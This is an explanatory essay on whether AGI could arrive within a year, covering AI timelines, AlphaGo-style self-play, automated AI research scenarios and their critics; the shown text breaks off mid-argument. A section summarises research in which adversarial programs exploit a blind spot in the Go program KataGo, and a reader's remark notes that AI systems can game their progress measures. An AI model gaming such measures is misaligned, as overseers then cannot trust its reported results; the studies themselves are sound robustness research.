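# Could AGI arrive within a year if it has to learn from the real world?

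## What does it mean to say that AGI is a year or less away?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. DeepMind, now part of Google, put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI took up the same goal five years later, as Kahn recounts in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). Researchers have never agreed on when such a system might exist, and in the autumn of 2026 their disagreement narrowed to whether it could happen within about a year.

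On 10 November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35–65%. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on the pace of progress at the AI developer Anthropic as the biggest single reason. The report is by METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even among AI safety researchers is that the most extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

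One reason to expect a longer wait is that expertise may depend on experience in the job. A trial lawyer learns from lost cases and a product manager from failed launches, and thinking faster does not bring a trial forward. If expertise does depend on this kind of experience, an AI system would need years of use in the world to acquire it, however much computing power its developer owned. The argument also assumes that skills an AI system gains in training carry over poorly to unfamiliar work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended that view for decades, and R&D World quotes him as saying that current systems often run into problems outside the kinds of things in their training. If he is wrong, a model might do well in a job it had never practised.

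Such doubts are compatible with taking AI seriously. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, argues that the best sceptical arguments concern only speed and scale, and do not count against the claim that AI is heading towards automated research and very high ability. So the dispute is largely about dates, and it matters what event each date refers to.

### Timeline and take-off

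People use "a year" to describe both timelines and take-off. A timeline is the time from now until a stated AI milestone, so someone with a one-year AGI timeline in December 2026 expects AGI by about December 2027. Take-off is the period from when AI can automate AI research until superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Someone who expects a one-year take-off thinks superintelligence will arrive within about a year of AI systems starting to do the research that produces better AI systems, a loop called recursive self-improvement. That person may think the loop starts in 2027 or in 2045.

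AGI can be more than a year away even if take-off would be fast, and it can arrive within a year even if take-off is slow. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A forecaster with that median could consistently expect a take-off of a year or less, with superintelligence arriving in 2029 or 2030. Take-off would be fast, yet in April 2026 AGI would still have been more than two years away. If a developer had instead built AGI by April 2027, and progress had then slowed because each further gain needed new chip factories or long experiments, a one-year timeline would have been correct and take-off would have been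 slow.

Some forecasters expect AGI soon without also claiming that superintelligence will quickly follow. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer in spring 2026 that AGI would come "within the next couple years" and would handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. R&D World's report of the remark includes no claim about how soon superintelligence would follow. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has separate forecasts for timelines and take-off.

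In the argument for AGI by the end of 2027, however, the two claims depend on each other. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they expect the resulting loop to speed up the remaining progress. One of their simpler extrapolations puts automated research in July or September 2027. A one-year take-off starting in September would end in September 2028, and AGI, which would arrive somewhere along the way, could easily come after the end of 2027. A forecaster who accepts both automated research in 2027 and a one-year take-off therefore still has reason to doubt a one-year timeline for AGI, because only the first few months of take-off would fit inside it.

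### Three milestones

Forecasters also predict the timing of different events. Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including a system gaining particular capabilities, AI having some impact in the physical world, and humans being out of the loop in AI research. He also uses "superintelligence" broadly enough to include a system that can fully automate AI research but might be mediocre at everything else. The question of real-world learning requires distinguishing three milestones.

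The narrowest of these definitions of AGI is AI that automates AI research. The AI Futures Project calls this a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and defines it as an AI that a company would choose to rely on with no human researchers, rather than keep the best human researchers in the world and have no AI. Practice in the outside world probably matters least for this kind of AI, because it can change code, train a model and read the result on the company's own computers, without waiting for an outside event such as a jury's verdict or a harvest. Experiments still take time and use scarce computing power. Someone also has to decide which abilities are worth improving, and a model's test scores can rise without the model becoming more useful.

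AI that does all expert computer work is a much higher bar. The AI Futures Project calls this top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. A TED-AI would more than qualify as an AGI, since an AGI need not beat the best specialist in every field. The argument from practice is strongest against this milestone. Lawyers, fund managers and marketing directors work at screens, but judges, investors and customers determine whether their work succeeds, often months later. These outcomes are real-world feedback, meaning information that comes only from acting on people, markets, organisations or physical things.

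People also easily mistake doing one task for doing a whole job. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gives radiology as an example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. He says computer vision became superhuman at studying scans around 2019 or 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew, because studying scans is one task in a job whose purpose is to diagnose disease. Huang sells the chips that run these systems and may overstate how good they are, but his distinction still holds. To meet the TED-AI standard, AI would have to do all of a radiologist's intellectual work, including the parts that nobody has turned into a test.

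The last milestone is AI whose effects have spread through the physical economy, including factories, hospitals, farms and building sites. Williams notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Those who expect a rapid transformation speak of perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. On any view, this milestone requires contact with the world, because somebody has to build the robots, and patients have to take a new drug for months before a trial can show that it works. A person can forecast AGI by December 2027 without expecting any of these effects by then.

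Deploying AGI therefore comes later than building it. A developer might finish a system and then spend months testing it privately. After release, customers would have to buy it, connect it to their records and reorganize their work around it, and some would need a regulator's approval first. An office that looks the same in January 2028 as it did in 2026 would be weak evidence that no AGI existed.

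If AI systems become competent only through use, developers have to deploy weaker systems widely and learn from the results before they can build AGI. Slow adoption of today's models would then delay AGI itself as well as its effects. Someone who cites hospitals' or law firms' caution about adopting AI as a reason for long AGI timelines is assuming that competence requires this kind of use. If it doesn't, their caution would delay only AGI's effects on the economy.

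### How developers make current models

Whether an AI system can learn from being used depends on how its developer built it. The large language models behind today's leading systems go through two main kinds of training before public release.

The first is pretraining on text. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any given input. During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. A program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. The model learns facts, styles and patterns of reasoning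 from records that other people have left, including published accounts of negotiations it never took part in.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, follows pretraining. The developer places the model in training environments, which are simulated tasks with an automatic score. A typical one might contain a faulty program and a set of tests that a correct repair would pass. The model makes many attempts, the tests score each one, and the training procedure changes the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. Brockman told his interviewer that when OpenAI improves pretraining, this later process goes faster because the model "needs to make fewer mistakes". The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check easily and reliably. A formal proof can be checked this way, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a merger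 was wise.

A model's weights stay mostly fixed after release. The model can still use the conversation so far, or notes saved from earlier sessions, so it can adapt a good deal within a piece of work. But if it mishandles a client on Monday, the weights that produced the mistake will be the same on Tuesday. The developer can use records of such failures to train a later version, which takes a new training run. Lasting improvement from experience without such a run is called continual learning. Kahn writes that current models cannot learn from experience the way a person does.

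Models learn by trial and error mainly in simulations, and they have mostly stopped changing by the time they work with real clients and in real markets. Much of the case for the slow view depends on this. But it is a limitation of current engineering, and a SAR would presumably work on changing it. The fast view could also be right without continual learning if practice in simulations carries over well enough to real jobs.

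### Claims that AGI already exists

Some people say that AGI has already arrived, which would make talk of a timeline pointless. Huang said so in March 2026, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI could start and grow a technology business worth $1 billion. Huang replied that he thought AGI in this sense had been achieved, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever", as Kahn reports. He had in mind something like a social app that many people use for a couple of months and then abandon. In the same interview he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript. An AI system could pass Fridman's test with one lucky product and still fail at most office jobs. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang repeated the announcement that September.

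Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, made a more careful case in a *Nature* comment in early 2026. They use an individual human as the standard for general intelligence. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence cannot require freedom from error or mastery of every field, because no person has either. They then set out three tiers of evidence: adequate conversation at the lowest tier, olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several domains at the expert tier, and revolutionary scientific breakthroughs at the superhuman tier. They judge that leading language models already meet the first two.

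That is a defensible use of the word "general", but it sets a lower bar than the forecasts for 2027 do. A person with general intelligence cannot do the work of a surgeon, a tax lawyer and a chip designer, whereas AI that can do nearly all intellectual work must be able to do the thinking part of all three jobs. The academics also count "instant learning" among the unfair demands people make of machines, which is fair, since humans do not learn instantly either. But an ordinary adult can learn a new trade over a few years and retain it, and the three tiers, as Johnson describes them, measure how well a system performs now. A model could meet the expert tier without being able to improve at a job by doing it.

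In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus objects that the *Nature* comment succeeds only by redefining AGI, a term that originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones. He has a point about the early usage, but definitions have varied more than his objection implies. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term in 1997, applied it to systems usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter later described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Kahn, who collects these definitions, also quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, who requires only that a system can do the kinds of cognitive things people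 can typically do.

Recent attempts at measurement set an intermediate standard. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Legg, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say the field has no clear framework for tracking progress. They propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties. To count as AGI, a system would have to at least match the median person on all ten. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, uses a well-educated adult as its standard and gives ten components of cognition equal weight. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. Developers have since released stronger models, so the 57% score doesn't show how close AI is to this standard in December 2026. Even a score of 100% would not amount to a TED-AI, because a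 well-educated adult is not a top expert in any particular field.

The scores are more useful for showing where AI was weak. *A Definition of AGI* identifies long-term memory storage as an especially serious deficit in 2025 models, and Kahn's summary of the DeepMind paper lists learning from experience among the areas where AI did worse than even average people.

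## What did AlphaGo and its successors learn by playing themselves, and what made that possible?

Today's language models mostly stop learning once people start using them, but some earlier programs learned an entire skill from their own experience. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround the larger area. It began with random moves and improved through self-play, which means training by playing against copies of itself. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

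Some people who expect rapid AI progress see this as a sign that machines can learn in days what took people centuries of practice. Whether the same could happen in law or management depends on where AlphaGo Zero's feedback came from.

### The training loop

The first AlphaGo started by learning from 30 million moves of expert human play, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). DeepMind trained one neural network to predict an expert's next move, then improved it by having it play against itself. A second network learned to predict who would win. This program beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

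AlphaGo Zero used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network that starts with random weights. For any board position, the network outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and a number, v, that estimates whether the player to move will win, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

The program then improves on these guesses with a tree search, which tries out possible continuations before it settles on a move. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move. Each simulation starts at the current position and steps forward, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate of the winning chances in earlier simulations that went through that move. U is a bonus for moves that the search has neglected:

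U = c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position, n is the number that have tried this move, and c is a constant. The search therefore starts with the moves to which the network gives the highest probabilities and shifts towards those that lead to good positions. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.

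The program turns the number of simulations that went through each move into a new set of probabilities, π. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 400 of its 1,600 simulations on it, the program would play that move 25% of the time early in a game. It chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

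Each position from the game now comes with two targets, π and z. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the following quantity, plus a small penalty on large weights:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term is large when the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from those of the search, so retraining would push the 10% in the example towards 25%. The new network guides the next round of searches, which produce stronger games to learn from. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best network to replace it.

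The search plays better than the network does alone, so retraining the network on the search's choices could keep improving it. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap gives the stronger player about a 75% chance of winning, the final network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The results of the games also kept the program from merely confirming its own mistakes, because the rules of Go determined who had won regardless of what the network had predicted.

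### Games, hardware and results

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. A more general successor, AlphaZero, played the chess program Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied AlphaZero to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The table gives the result of a 100-game match after each training run.

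| Program and game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins–draws–losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero (larger network), Go | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–0–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28–72–0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90–2–8 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60–0–40 |

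AlphaGo Master had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Elmo was the reigning computer shogi champion.

AlphaZero's first chess match against Stockfish was less convincing than the score suggests. chess24 reported critics' complaints that Stockfish had too little memory and could not manage its own time. DeepMind then ran a stricter match of 1,000 games, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings, both by a large margin.

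The training times are short partly because DeepMind used so much hardware. AlphaGo Zero's training used 64 graphics processors to update the network and more machines to generate the games. It played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which people sometimes mistake for its training hardware. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs just to generate games. AlphaGo Zero took 0.4 seconds a move in training, so if a game of Go lasts 200 moves, playing its 4.9 million games one after another would have taken more than 12 years. DeepMind finished them in three days by running many games at once. The three days also exclude the years of research behind the method.

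AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples to learn Go, and training on them produced a weaker player. DeepMind trained a second network, of the same design, to predict expert moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and came to favor some that professionals had not known. It learned "ladders", a pattern of captures that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

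AlphaZero then showed that the method was not specific to Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it was the first program to show that a game-playing system could be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, so the chess player could not play Go. In the announcement, *AlphaZero* (2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues wrote that AI systems can master specific skills while "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

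### What the method needs

Go met five conditions that made this kind of training possible:

- The program had an exact simulator, so a position it looked ahead to was the one it would really face.
- The rules stayed the same.
- Every game ended with an unambiguous result.
- Games were so cheap that the program could afford to lose millions of them.
- Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, which kept the games informative from the first random moves to the last.

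Chess meets all five conditions. The only real complication is that games can be drawn, which AlphaZero handled by predicting a game's expected result instead of the chance of winning.

Formal mathematics meets most of these conditions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language and a program checks every step. The rules are fixed, the checker either accepts or rejects a proof, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. Unlike Go, though, it has no opponent. A game of Go always has a winner, however weak the players are, whereas a system could attempt a hard theorem a million times without finding a proof, and so learn almost nothing about which attempts were better. A person or another program has to supply problems that are just within reach. A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement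 matches what the mathematician meant.

Running a company meets almost none of the conditions. No simulator can predict how customers will respond to a product that doesn't exist yet, and competitors and governments change the rules. Results are also ambiguous, because a chief executive can raise this year's profit by cutting research that would have produced profits over the next decade. Above all, a company cannot go back to before a merger and try something else, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search returned to the current position and tried a continuation 1,600 times a turn. Developers can build training environments for parts of office work, but a simulated sales call is useful only to the extent that the simulated customer behaves like a real one.

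Developing a drug is somewhere in between. The laws of chemistry don't change, and a well-designed trial can give a fairly clear answer. But nobody can simulate a patient accurately enough to replace the trial, and each trial is slow, expensive and potentially dangerous. The result also depends on what researchers measure, since a drug may shrink tumours without helping patients live longer. Some steps, such as predicting how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, are much easier to check, so AI could become very good at them well before it can develop a drug on its own.

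The comparison with Go therefore fits some tasks well and others poorly, often within one profession. It also doesn't show whether a system needs all five conditions, and DeepMind's later programs did without some of them.

### Learning without the rules, and learning from people

AlphaZero's search used an exact simulator, built from the game's true rules, to work out what would follow each move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), searched using a model it had learned instead. The model predicts only what is needed for planning: the likely next moves, the eventual result and any points scored along the way. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

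This weakens the claim that AI can plan only where a programmer has written down the rules. But MuZero still learned its model from a great many real games, with real scores and results. Even a version designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames of each Atari game, more than five weeks of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A company that needed this much trial and error to learn about its market would run out of money before it learned enough.

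The benefit of planning also depended on the game. In Go, MuZero's play kept improving with longer searches, just as it would have with the true rules. In Atari, longer searches helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate in Atari. If they are right, extra thinking time helps less when a system's model of its surroundings is less accurate, which matters for any argument that fast thinking can replace experience.

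AlphaStar went back to human data to learn StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and an army in real time and can see only part of the map. DeepMind (2019) reported in January that its network had first learned by imitating anonymised human games. Imitation alone beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays at about the level of a middling human, in 95% of games. The developers then had many versions play one another in a league. The final system, which DeepMind (2019) described that October, again started the league with agents that had learned from people, and it ranked above 99.8% of human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

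Training may have started with human games because random commands in StarCraft almost never produce a working strategy, so a program that knew nothing would get little useful feedback. The league dealt with a different problem. The best plan depends on the opponent's plan, so a program that practises only against itself may learn to beat its own style and little else.

AlphaStar resembles a modern language model more than AlphaGo Zero does, because AlphaStar and language models both imitate people first and then improve by trial and error. An AI system without a perfect simulator can therefore start learning a profession from what people have recorded. It still needs some source of feedback to surpass them, which AlphaStar had because every game of StarCraft has a winner.

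### The hole in a superhuman Go program

Self-play can also leave weaknesses that nobody notices. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through an AlphaZero-style loop. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against a frozen copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attackers won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

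The attackers were bad at Go, and amateurs could beat them. Their main trick was to let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer added examples of the trick to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether such defences worked. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 91% of games with a new trick, and another version of the attacker won 56% against a still later KataGo that searched very deeply. Tseng and colleagues also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's computing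 power, then won 81% of games at a moderate search depth. Using a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same strengths and way of reasoning may never explore the positions that expose a shared mistake.

KataGo is still superhuman. It beats professionals who play normally, and the researchers needed a good deal of computing power to find its weakness. People have blind spots too, but a professional who lost to the same trick twice would probably work out what was happening before the third game. KataGo couldn't learn from its losses because its weights were frozen, and it lost to one attacker in 1,007 games out of 1,052. An AI lawyer or trader with a comparable weakness would face people who are paid to find it, and practicing against copies of itself would prepare it poorly.

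### Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero quickly became evidence in a long-running dispute about AI take-off between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson thought AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, which a whole economy of companies would supply.

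In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, which appeared two days after DeepMind's announcement, Yudkowsky argued that the result favoured his side because one laboratory had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified the program and got a better player. He also stressed that Go programs had gone from "nobody has come close to winning against a professional" to far beyond any human in about two years, without any program improving its own design. He thought that if ordinary research could produce such a jump, self-improvement could hardly be slower.

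Yudkowsky conceded that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, so a defender of slow progress could argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. Yudkowsky doubted this, partly because people manage to learn such facts from one another. He asked his opponents to state the assumption openly and watch for evidence against it. The assumption is less arbitrary than he made it sound, because it follows from how AlphaGo Zero worked. The rules already contained every fact the program needed, and millions of games only brought out their consequences. Self-play could not have taught it facts that don't follow from the rules, such as what people in Seoul would pay for a Go lesson.

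Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, not about single tasks. Simple, general tools such as sorting algorithms and linear regression have long outperformed people at particular jobs, and he saw AlphaGo Zero as another useful tool of that kind. He expected such broad growth to take complicated combinations of many tools, so he learned little from the discovery of one more. He also accepted that both views were hard to prove wrong.

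Hanson was right that success at Go says little about breadth, but he gave too little weight to how much simpler AlphaGo Zero was than earlier Go programs. Those programs had relied on hand-written features, and DeepMind got a stronger player by removing them. Language models have since provided some evidence for both men's views. A single network can now write code, translate and answer legal questions, a wider range than Hanson's picture of specialised parts would suggest. But it gets much of that range from human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero didn't use.

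Programs can pass through the human range quickly once a method suits the task, but this isn't a general law. Go programs that used tree search had reached a strong amateur level before AlphaGo. AlphaGo beat its first professional in October 2015, and by January 2017 a later version was beating the best players 60–0. Human ability covers a small part of the possible range in Go, and nothing in the training loop stopped progress at the best human level. Progress in chess was much slower. Programs were entering human tournaments in the 1960s, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 1997. Go also had one score that captured the whole skill, whereas no such score exists for being a good doctor.

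### Mathematics in 2026

The comparison with self-play has held up best in mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs a test called FrontierMath. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI system scored about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't plausibly explain most of the rise.

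Unlike test problems, new theorems have no known answers to check against. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, many of them with proofs in Lean. Lean's checker has verified every step of those proofs, so a reader doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. The rest need human referees. The Next Web reports OpenAI's own warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026).

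Scores rose from about 5% to almost everything in 14 months, in a field that people find extremely hard, much as happened in Go. This is strong evidence that AI can improve very quickly where a computer can check the work, but much weaker evidence that these systems taught themselves mathematics as AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go. Their pretraining included textbooks and published proofs, so their starting point is closer to the first AlphaGo's. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the later training used Lean, who or what chose the practice problems, or how many attempts the model made, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from practice against a checker and how much from better use of existing mathematical writing. Only the first kind of improvement would depend on having a checker, which managers and trial lawyers lack.

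## How could automated AI research lead to AGI within a year?

The fast view requires AI that is very good at AI research and can then work out how to learn other jobs, so it doesn't need an equivalent of the proof checker for every profession. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, gives a recent version of this argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, he believed AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could plausibly happen in 2027.

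The argument is that AI first takes over coding and then the rest of AI research. Developers then run a great many copies of it at high speed, and the copies find better algorithms. These get more out of the chips a developer already owns, so progress doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. In the final step, the improved systems quickly learn law, medicine and everything else. AGI arrives only at this step, and the mathematical model that people usually cite for the fast view covers only the steps before it.

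### From coding to research

Coding is the first part of research to be automated because it is the easiest to train AI for. Tests can check a program, and AI developers already employ expert programmers, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* points out. Automating coding alone would have a limited effect. If a researcher spends half her week programming and AI makes that half instantaneous, she can do at most twice as much, because she still has to choose experiments, interpret them and decide what to drop.

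However, people can move to the tasks AI can't yet do. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for Forethought, a research organisation that has done much of the modelling of AI take-off, Eth and Davidson (2025) calculate that once AI does 95% of research tasks, the remaining 5% could get 20 times as much human effort as before. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish "within a year or two". He expected to see this first in a model some way behind the best.

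Once AI can do all the work of AI research, the number of copies that can run matters. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the same chips can run many copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The number of copies grows with the size of the training run. Under a common scaling rule, a developer with 100 times the computing power makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power to run, so the developer can run ten times as many copies.

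The copies would also work long hours. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimates that current AI works at about ten times human speed and that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. These figures are roughly consistent, since working all 168 hours of a week at ten times human speed would equal 42 forty-hour weeks.

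But a copy that works quickly may also need far more steps than a person. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that the first fully automated researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand experts. They expect falling costs to remove this limit soon afterwards. Noahpinion also reports that the futurist Ramez Naam thinks swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Copies of one model share its mistakes, much as copies of KataGo shared a blind spot in Go, so a million of them may achieve much less than a million independent researchers.

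### AI 2027 and Situational Awareness

Two scenarios estimate how quickly automated AI research could lead to AGI. In *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of its AI coder, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed, yet its algorithms improve only about four times as fast as they would with humans alone. By September, it has 300,000 copies of a successor that is better than any human at AI research and thinks about 50 times as fast as a human. Its algorithms now improve about 50 times as fast as they would with humans alone, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

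In this scenario, automated researchers must do more than make AI cheaper. As Transformer summarises it, AI systems create the data and training environments for the next generation and discover a learning algorithm about as efficient as a human's. They then learn new fields mostly from AI-made data, with a little human data or real-world use to confirm that the algorithm works.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, had made a similar argument in 2024, in part II of *Situational Awareness*, "From AGI to Superintelligence". He starts from the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading developer and imagines more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Better algorithms were already adding about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year the same chips could do the work of about three times as many. He thinks automated research could fit ten years of this progress into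 less than one, a gain of five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He compares the result to another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, starting from AGI.

Both scenarios already assume severe diminishing returns. Aschenbrenner's 100,000-fold increase in researchers makes progress only about ten times faster, and OpenBrain's enormous staff of coders makes it four times faster. A critic therefore has to argue that the speedup would be smaller than these estimates. If Aschenbrenner's workforce sped progress up three times instead of ten, the decade of progress he expects in one year would take more than three.

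Aschenbrenner also starts from a more advanced system. The explosion in *Situational Awareness* begins with AGI and ends in superintelligence, whereas OpenBrain in *AI 2027* begins with an AI coder that still needs humans for much of the research. *AI 2027* is therefore more useful for judging whether AGI itself could arrive within a year.

### Six years of progress in one

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) imagines that AI systems good at AI research will make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. OpenAI released those models in 2020 and 2026, so he means roughly six years of progress in one. His year begins once a developer has a system like "GPT-7 or GPT-8 or whatever it ends up being", and by the end of it he expects AI that is generally capable in the way people are. Because this is a claim about take-off, it implies AGI by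 December 2027 only if the year begins almost immediately.

He bases it on the mathematics results of 2026. AI has been much better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, which makes it less useful to mathematicians, who want understanding. But an AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe works, so trying thousands of variations would be more useful in AI research than testing thousands of random conjectures would be in mathematics.

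Patel's example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier because many of the ideas were already circulating. He may well be right, but the useful ideas are easier to pick out in hindsight. A researcher in 2015 would have had to test them along with many others that led nowhere. AI could be more persistent than people at this testing, but it would need chips for every trial.

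Automated AI research also needs a way to tell whether a trial succeeded. Patel points to how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and to more general tests such as how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. Cindy Wu, one of his readers, objected that defining a measure a system can't game is most of the work of making AGI. Patel replied that a real advance in learning improves results on many measures at once. For example, the transformer began as a translation method and was later used to generate images, and developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple code.

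I think Wu's point survives in a narrower form.

 

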